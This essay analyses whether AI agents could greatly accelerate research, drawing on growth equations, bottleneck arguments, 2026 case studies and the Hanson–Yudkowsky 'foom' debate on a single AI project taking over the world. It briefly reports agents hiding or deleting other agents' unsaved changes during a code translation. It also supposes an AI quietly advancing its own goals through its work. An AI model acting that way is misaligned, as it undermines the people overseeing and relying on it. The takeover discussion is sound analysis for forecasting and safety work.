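Anyone can use the published theorems. Only OpenAI has the withheld Yang–Mills proof, but physicists already assume that the theory is sound, so secrecy gives the company no obvious practical advantage. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the result most likely to lead to technology, since a faster algorithm can be worth a great deal to whoever has it first. OpenAI published that disproof and says only that it "re-opens questions" about how fast the problems covered by the hypothesis could be solved.

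The evidence is also stronger for some of the three claims about what AI could contribute than for others. The Navier–Stokes run supports a narrow form of the group claim, because a large group of agents, using a method people had developed and working under human direction, did in four days what society had not done in 90 years in one small field. No published result tests the lone-agent claim, because no company has reported giving a problem this difficult to one agent and letting it work without help.

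## Why more research effort yields less than proportionate technology

Unlike a mathematical proof, most technology needs a laboratory, a factory or volunteer patients, and AI agents can't supply these just by thinking. Even where research is mostly thinking, doubling the number of researchers has rarely doubled the rate of progress.

### The research equation

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation like this one, where ^ means "to the power of":

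**growth rate of technology = a × R^λ × A^(−β)**

*R* is research effort, which includes human researchers and the effective research labour of any AI agents. *A* is the level of technology a field has already reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *a* is a constant that depends on the field.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or if the people who join later are less able. With a λ of 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.

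β (beta) measures how much harder a field gets as it advances. People tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the difficult ones for their successors. Each time the level of technology doubles, the growth that a given effort produces falls by a factor of 2^β. Kremer's simple model of population and technology is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates β for the US economy and several narrower fields. It measures the effective number of researchers as research spending divided by the wages of educated workers. For the whole economy, that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has nearly halved, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold.

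| Field | β | Effort needed for the same growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, transistor count | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Listed US companies, sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy, productivity | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat, yield per acre | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 110 times |

Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so chips are the usual example of a field that has become harder. But density rose about three million-fold in that time, so each doubling made the next only slightly harder, and chips have the lowest positive β that Bloom and colleagues found. Cotton was an exception, since its research became more productive by one of two measures.

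Part of the decline comes from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so researchers must make larger and larger absolute improvements to produce the same number of ideas. Companies may also have shifted their research towards defending products they already sell, which would lower growth per researcher even if ideas were no harder to find.

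The estimates of β assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues also tried 0.75. They call halving the growth of research effort, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0.5, an "extreme adjustment", and say there is no consensus on the right value. Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers can help each other.

Duplication could make λ lower for AI than for people. Bloom and colleagues expect a sudden rise in research effort to cause more duplication than a gradual one, and a company could multiply its agents within a year. Copies of one model also tend to pursue the same ideas. But λ could instead be higher for AI, because the millionth copy is as able as the first, whereas a country that wanted a million extra physicists would have to recruit less talented people.

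### A hundred times the effort

Suppose research effort in the whole economy suddenly rose a hundredfold and then stayed there. Progress would at first be 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5, or about 32 times as fast if it is 0.75. The speedup would then start to shrink because of β.

To see how quickly, suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5 percent a year, roughly the average that Bloom and colleagues give. If its growth rate just after the increase is *g*, the equation implies that after *t* years

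**A^β = 1 + βgt**

where *A* starts at 1. The table applies this to the first ten years. The value of β is different in each row because a lower λ attributes more of the historical decline to duplication and less to ideas getting harder.

| λ | Immediate speed-up | β that fits the US data | Years of normal progress in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 2.0 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 2.7 | 65 |
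| 1 | 100 times | 3.4 | 77 |

By the tenth year, growth has fallen back to between 3 and 4 percent a year in every row. Across these values of λ, the immediate speed-up varies by a factor of ten, but progress over the decade by less than a factor of two.

Sustaining fast progress requires research effort to keep rising. Using the same kind of equation, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort. Over ten years, it would grow about ten million-fold, which by the equation would produce more than three centuries of progress.

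If this equation were complete, AI's contribution could still be enormous, though diminishing returns would greatly reduce it. But the equation treats research as a single activity and assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of anything else.

### A step that nobody can speed up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

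**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)**

If AI does nine tenths of the work a thousand times faster, the project finishes only 9.9 times sooner. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 10. The size of the remaining part matters far more than the AI's speed:

| Part that AI can't speed up | Speed-up if AI does the rest 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
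| 0.1% | 500 times |

A fixed bottleneck limits progress differently from a low λ. With a λ of 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort still makes progress a thousand times faster, but if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, no increase in effort can make progress more than ten times faster.

The economist Charles Jones, who worked on the estimates of β above, makes a broader version of this argument, known as "weak links". Producing almost anything requires many different tasks, and doing a lot of one does little to make up for doing too little of another. Kremer named his version after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and would have done so even if the rest of the shuttle had been twice as good.

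In this theory, the main quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even unlimited automation of some tasks has a finite effect. If those tasks originally accounted for a share *s* of the cost, and the amount of work on the other tasks stays the same, the limit is

**greatest possible gain = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))**

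When σ is 0.5, this gives the same limit as Amdahl's formula, so automating nine tenths of the work raises output at most tenfold. The limit is 2.2-fold when σ is 0.25 and 1,000-fold when it is 0.75. Economists who agree that there are bottlenecks can therefore still expect very different increases in output.

### Can better thinking shrink the bottleneck?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

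- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and machines take time to build.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. More clever theorists can't replace a larger particle accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change slow things down, and an AI should not simply override them.
- Physical laws put some things out of reach, such as travelling faster than light.

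He thinks physical laws are the only absolute limits, and he expects intelligence to find ways around most of the others over time. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than the number of his "geniuses" multiplied by their speed.

An able researcher can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, as well as think faster between them. In the earlier example of two thinkers choosing among a billion hypotheses, the better one needed 30 observations and the other needed 72. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time, dividing their number by 2.4 raises Amdahl's limit on the speedup from 10 times to 24 times.

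More effective drugs could also make clinical trials faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs have little or no effect. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a trial of a drug that delays dementia by five years may still take about five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease.

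MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful ones. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to staff them. They also say that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine stood still.

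The average across fields is the right measure for someone adding up discoveries, but not for someone waiting for a cure, who gains nothing from rapid progress in mathematics if medicine stays slow. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But no amount of extra thinking is enough if a bottleneck stays the same size, so their allowance is sufficient only if AI also shrinks the bottleneck. Whether it would is disputed.

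### Software

Software is a good test of these arguments because AI is already fast at one stage of the work and people still control others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

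| What the developer produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage on the way to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate σ at 0.25, so software is among the cases where automating part of the work has a small effect.

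Counting releases may understate the gain, though, because each release now contains about twice as many commits as before and could be a bigger improvement. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

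*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company in more detail. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The researchers had records for 802 developers, and the company took no part in the analysis.

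The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Two stricter methods give an increase of only about 1.15 times, and one of those results isn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with practice. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit what developers could spend on AI.

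Spending on the main AI tool rose 20-fold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while output grew by a factor of about 1.7. If output grew as a power of spending, the exponent would be about 0.18, so doubling spending would raise output by 13 percent. This shows how little extra AI work can add when the number of people directing it stays the same. It isn't an estimate of λ, because most of the effort still came from engineers, and the calculation doesn't include their numbers.

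The company also shows how a bottleneck can move. With three times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, the load on each reviewer doubled. The company let AI review more of the code, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Many of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes engineers later had to undo didn't rise, so the company seems to have got around part of the bottleneck without an obvious loss of quality. But He and colleagues couldn't measure how easy the code will be to maintain, and the gains were much smaller in older parts of the company's software.

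### A year's work in eleven days

The most impressive software result of 2026 comes from an AI company's own staff. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, one of the main programming languages of the web. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased version of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says this took 11 days and estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

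He spent about three hours discussing the conversion rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At first, some agents hid or deleted changes that others hadn't saved, until he restricted the commands they could use. The work then went too slowly, so he divided it among four groups of 16 agents. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for mistakes. At the peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

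When AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust, checking and repair took most of the time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished writing the code in about two days, then had some 1,600 errors to fix before the program would even build. If they had written the code instantly, the project would still have taken nine days.

Anthropic began using the new version in its Claude Code product on 17 June, 44 days after the work started. Willison found traces of it in his own copy, which supports Sumner's account that the translation works in practice. If humans had taken a year to do the translation and the same delay had followed before release, the whole process would have taken about nine times as long as it did with AI, compared with 33 times for the translation alone. But the year is only Sumner's estimate, and Anthropic may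 have had many reasons for choosing that release date.

The task was also unusually suitable for agents. They had a working program to copy and a set of tests with a million checks, so they could tell whether their version behaved correctly, much as Lean checks a proof. Nobody had to decide what the program should do, and the result was a more reliable version of an existing tool.

### Research on AI

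Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work without such a clear target. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

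The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents had ideas similar to the researchers', but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

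The agents failed mainly because they lacked judgment about what would count as a good answer. Slow experiments and limited computing power had little to do with it, and a larger budget wouldn't have helped because the agents didn't use the one they had. In the research equation, poor judgment lowers the quality of the effort. A better model might fix this, though a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

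The evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result is a poor guide to what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the percentages come from ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

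These two statements are compatible. If the work Claude led had once taken 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The total effect could be larger because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year is too uncertain to contradict the company's statement.

The need to run experiments would limit even a model with excellent judgment. Researchers learn whether a new training method works by training models with it, and a large training run can occupy a company's chips for weeks. Agents can design smaller tests and find mistakes before a run starts, but if a method works only at large scale, someone has to pay for a large run to find out.

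### Biology

Biology has the same problem more severely, because its experiments involve living things. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which according to MacAskill and Moorhouse would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Like lines of code, these predictions come early in the process. A drug company still has to find a molecule that affects the right protein, then test whether the molecule is safe and helps patients.

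In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group of researchers in Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. The group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to a New York Times article from the same month, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

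Both sides have an interest in how people divide the credit. If the group is right, Claude contributed to a project after people had already done years of slow work on it. That would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence of how fast AI could make such a discovery from the beginning. We would need to know how long the group would have taken to finish without Claude.

### Where thinking is the main limit

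More thinking should help most in pure mathematics, algorithm design, and software with good tests, because researchers in these fields can check an idea on a computer, often within minutes. If people had to read and approve every result, they would become the bottleneck, but a company can let machines do more of the checking.

AI research, materials science and computational biology are in between. Agents can discard many bad ideas by calculation, then use chips or laboratory time to test the few that remain. How much this helps depends on how well the calculations predict experimental results. If a simulation is wrong about which materials will work, running it on a million more may only produce more false leads.

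Thinking limits progress less in drug trials, crop breeding and particle physics. A breeder can use AI to choose which plants to cross, but still has to wait for the offspring to grow. If physicists already have several theories and no accelerator powerful enough to distinguish them, ten more theories would help little, though a design for a cheaper accelerator might help a lot.

A project can also run short of different things at different times. The Manhattan Project needed some difficult physics, but by early May 1945 the uranium bomb was ready except for the uranium, and the designers had to wait until July for Oak Ridge to produce enough. During that wait, a better physicist at Los Alamos could not have made the bomb arrive sooner.

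## Whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world

A project that gets past these bottlenecks still has competitors. If one company has agents that do research, others probably have them too, so the project must out-invent a society that also uses AI. It must also keep others from using its discoveries, or they won't give it a lead.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their 2008 blog posts and the transcript of a 2011 live debate. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly making itself more intelligent. Both expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but Hanson expected the whole world economy to speed up together. He put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at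 less than 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson asks the reader to imagine investing in a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the reader that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

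The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea years before others and a skilled team to pursue it, though he never claimed he would take over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved him. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools.

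If that is how innovation works, a project with a thousandth of the world's research capacity will find roughly a thousandth of the pieces. It also needs the pieces others find, so it has to trade or read what they publish. Hanson thinks futurists underestimate this dependence. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead.

He also appeals to history. By his count, growth has jumped suddenly and stayed high only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the first jump, but latecomers to farming and industry still did well, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily. Three cases are very few, and he calls the evidence "useful, if weak".

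Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version of the argument, in which one small team would have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world, including all other AIs. Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt that this would happen, among them that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agrees with a reader who complains that the studies Hanson cites are much weaker than his wording suggests. Theft is important, though, because a project that can steal other people's discoveries and computers doesn't have to be the best inventor.

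### Why the gains might stay in one place

Yudkowsky mainly replies that intelligence differs from Engelbart's mouse because an AI that improves its own thinking gets better at finding the next improvement. He gives the example of a state that learns to run human researchers on chips one day before anybody else. If the state already has advanced nanotechnology, those researchers might be thinking a hundred thousand times as fast as people within an hour and a million times as fast an hour later, so the one-day lead would give them centuries of thinking time.

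Yudkowsky also expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. An improvement to one AI's code may be useless to another with a different design. Nobody can upgrade human brains at all, so even if many AIs did trade improvements, he thought humans would be left out, like a country that nobody can invest in.

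And an AI far enough ahead might not want to trade. Yudkowsky distinguishes three cases:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody runs away with the lead, even if nobody shares.
- Progress is steeper, so a project that hoards can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this.
- Progress contains cliffs, so that after one more discovery a project could take over even if everybody had shared until then.

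He put nanotechnology in the middle case and AI in the last.

Hanson answered that an AI growing from insignificance to world domination would need about sixty doublings of its capability, far more than growth economists or most AI researchers would predict. Yudkowsky thought the decisive period of growth was shorter, a hundredfold to millionfold improvement, or 7 to 20 doublings, before the AI gets nanotechnology. He believed these doublings would come quickly because human thinking has so many obvious flaws. Hanson replied that noticing such flaws doesn't tell you how to build a mind, just as noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to build a car.

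Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later made the case for gradual change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. The leading project would then be competing with rivals whose AI is nearly as good, rather than with a world that has none. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

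The same essay shows how steady progress could still look sudden. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, few people would notice its rise from 5 to 15, but its rise from 66 to 200 would change everything. A competitor one year behind on the same curve would be at 66 when the leader reached 200.

### Who has been right so far

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
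| What will the first human-like AI be? | Probably a digital copy of a human brain | Probably a program built from scratch | Yudkowsky was right |
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts typed in by hand, a promising start? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will AI developers converge on shared designs? | Yes, as with most technologies | No sign of it | Hanson was right, since nearly all leading language models use some form of the transformer, a design from 2017 |
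| Does AI need a lot of computing power? | Yes, cheaper hardware explains most successes | A single 2-gigahertz processor might be enough | Hanson was much closer |

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about human knowledge. Hanson said that AI would have to inherit much of what humanity had worked out and written down, and language models do. But he called it "pure fantasy" that anybody could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design, and developers built language models in a way much closer to that than to Cyc. Yudkowsky has since said that general ability turned out to need even less complicated designs than he had argued for.

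He was also partly right that AIs can't easily exchange thoughts. Engineers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if both started from the same trained model. But he missed that AIs would share languages anyway, so two models from rival companies can communicate ideas in English or Python.

These results support Hanson's view of diffusion, and no project has yet pulled far ahead of the others. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about AI that can do AI research largely by itself. In 2026, AI agents do part of that work under supervision.

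### Selling the work or keeping it

The UberTool scenario depends on a company choosing not to sell its best tools. In her AI Impacts essay, Grace expects the opposite. Most households sell their labour and buy what they need instead of building up private technology, and she sees no reason for AI systems to behave differently. The results of AI labour would then add to society's shared technology. The proceeds would go to the systems' owners, since an AI doesn't need wages to do the work it was trained for. The system could advance its own goals only through that work, for example by writing an advertisement that also slightly served them.

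This is a good argument about an AI system acting for itself, but it is weaker for the company that owns the system, because a company can sell some things and keep others. AI companies sell their models' answers but mostly keep their training methods secret. Economic theory gives a reason to expect this. According to a discussion of growth published by Epoch AI, in models named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, an innovator needs a patent or a trade secret to make innovating worth the cost. OpenAI used more than half of its chips in 2025 for training and experiments, so much of its capacity was already going into its own stock of knowledge.

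Selling a model's answers also helps competitors, who can train their own models on them. This technique, called distillation, gives them part of the better model's ability for much less than the original cost.

Grace argues that if most AI labour is for sale, an AI project should be compared with competitors who have bought some. She sees only three advantages for an independent AI agent over a person with equally good AI tools. First, there might be no tool equivalent to the agent. Second, an agent has the final goal available at every step, while a tool that does one part of the job may not. Third, using a built-in ability is smoother than picking up a tool. For example, being quick at mental arithmetic helps throughout a trip to the supermarket, but for one big financial decision anyone can use a calculator. So she expects agents to be far ahead in fast-moving situations, and people with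 tools to do well at large, slow tasks such as advanced science.

The Navier–Stokes problem was close to a test of this. Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with AI tools, were only about ten weeks behind OpenAI's agents, though by then they could read OpenAI's proof. People also directed the agents, so the comparison is between two mixtures of people and AI. Grace's condition that the tools be equally good also isn't met whenever a company keeps its best model for itself.

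### Can agents build on their own discoveries?

A project can develop a technology that nobody else has only if its agents keep building on one another's discoveries for months or years. If they start from the public literature each time, or keep returning to the same few ideas, the project's private knowledge won't grow. Developers have three main ways to carry knowledge forward.

The simplest way for agents to share results is to write them in files that the others can read. If each of 10,000 agents wrote one 500-token note a day, a day's notes would come to 5 million tokens, five times what fits in a million-token context. Someone or something therefore has to choose what each agent reads, as OpenAI's staff did with Codex in the Navier–Stokes run.

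An agent can also keep its own notes and reread them when it starts a new context. This lets it specialise, but the notes help nobody else until it shares them.

The third way is retraining. The developer adds the new results to the training data, and every copy of the next model starts out with that knowledge. Humans can't pass on knowledge this way. Retraining is slow and expensive, though, and it doesn't work well for a fact that appears only once in a huge amount of text.

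All three pass on mistakes as well as discoveries. If 2 percent of the notes are wrong and a new result depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is only 36 percent. Retraining can spread an error to every copy at once and make a model's output less varied. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lose the rarer parts of what the first one had learned.

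An AI can clearly build on its own results when a computer can check each one. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and training on the results. Within days it surpassed the best human players, without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side of the debate. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow systems to do this, and Go is a very narrow task.

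Two systems from 2025 did something similar with computer programs. One of them, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and keeps a varied collection of good ones to build on. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. It also shortened the training time of Google's language model Gemini by 1 percent. This shows AI helping to improve AI, but a company would need about 70 such savings in a row to double its training speed. These gains fit Hanson's picture of many small innovations, except that they all happened inside one company.

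The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The agent's success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system kept an archive of old versions, and it did much worse when the researchers made it always build on the latest one, because some versions that looked poor at first led to better ones later. But the language model inside the agent never changed, so the gains came from using the model's existing ability better.

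Agents have done less well at this without a reliable check. Li and colleagues' discussion groups often got worse as they grew, and Kirgis and colleagues' research agents soon gave up their most ambitious goals. However, sharing findings helped AgentFugue's small teams.

The best example of accumulation over a longer period is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Claude built over six weeks while Alpöge chose the direction. Lean could check each new piece before anything else relied on it, whereas a project accumulating chemistry knowledge privately would need laboratory results to keep errors out.

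### How long leads last

Epoch AI has found that a leading model stays in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Open models, which anybody can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. By comparison, the United States kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, even though Soviet spies had stolen much of the design.

These figures are for models, and a company may stay ahead for longer than seven weeks because its own next model can take first place. A company can also have a better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did when it translated Bun and OpenAI did with its mathematics model. OpenAI is also withholding its Yang–Mills proof. But rivals have unreleased models too, so secrecy makes it harder to tell who is ahead, and it isn't evidence that anyone is far ahead.

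The advantage of a seven-week lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If a model's useful capability doubles every four months, a company seven weeks ahead has about a third more of it than its nearest rival. If capability doubled every week, the same company would have 128 times as much. So even though leads have been short in the past, one company could get far ahead if AI starts to improve itself quickly, unless its rivals speed up too and the lead shrinks from weeks to days.

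It is also hard to stop a leading project's knowledge from reaching its rivals. A rumour alone prompted OpenAI to try the Millennium problems, and staff who change employers take what they know with them.

The leading AI companies also depend on suppliers for most of their computing power, which they buy or rent. Nvidia designs many of the chips, sells them to competing AI companies as well, and depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Data centres need power stations and grid connections, and all of this costs far more than a research laboratory could pay without investors or customers. Hanson lists this sort of interdependence among the things that keep competitors close together, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. If a company's agents invented a much better chip, the company would still have to show the design to whoever manufactured it.

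A company that uses better software to get twice as much from its existing chips doesn't need anybody's permission or a new power station. This is the kind of growth Yudkowsky had in mind, and it can stay secret for longer than growth that depends on new hardware. It may still need large experiments, but the company can run those on its own cluster.

Governments might step in too. Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to become all-powerful and people noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. A government takeover would change who held the lead, and it might make the lead last longer, since a state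 can forbid staff to leave and stop the company from selling.

### When a lead compounds

A simple model shows what all this depends on. Let *S* be the number of useful discoveries that a project has and nobody else does. Without any lead, the project would make *r* new discoveries a month. Each private discovery helps it make *g* more a month, and each stays private for an average of *T* months before it leaks or somebody else finds it. Then

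**monthly change in S = r + gS − S/T**

If *g* is smaller than 1/*T*, discoveries leak faster than they produce new ones, and the lead settles at *r*/(1/*T* − *g*). If *g* is larger, the lead keeps growing for as long as *g* stays above 1/*T*. The table assumes that *r* is 5.

| Extra discoveries a month per private discovery (g) | Lead if secrets last 4 months | Lead if secrets last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
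| 0 | 20 discoveries | 60 discoveries |
| 0.05 | 25 | 150 |
| 0.15 | 50 | grows without limit |
| 0.30 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A project can therefore keep a modest lead permanently without outgrowing the rest of the world. It uses everything the world publishes plus its own 20 or 50 secrets, and it replaces each secret it loses with a new one. To develop a separate technology, it needs its lead to grow faster than the world's shared knowledge. Diminishing returns make this harder, because they lower *g* as the easy discoveries run out.

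Different discoveries have very different values of *g* and *T*. A new drug does little to help find the next one, and to make money from it a company has to publish a patent and sell the pills. A better training method helps with everything the company does afterwards, and customers never see it. A theorem is in between, since it may help prove other theorems but brings little fame unless it is published. So the discoveries most likely to compound are improvements to AI research, especially if agents make them and only a few people learn the details.

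Faster AI doesn't necessarily favour the leader. Suppose *g* is 0.05 and secrets last four months, so a quarter of them become public each month. Suppose also that rivals' own research accounts for 0.15 of that 0.25, and departing staff and products account for the rest. If AI makes everybody's research ten times as fast, *g* rises to 0.5, but the rate at which rivals rediscover the leader's secrets rises from 0.15 to 1.5 a month, so the lead still doesn't compound. If only one project's research becomes ten times as fast, its *g* rises to 0.5 while the leak rate stays at 0.25, so its lead compounds.
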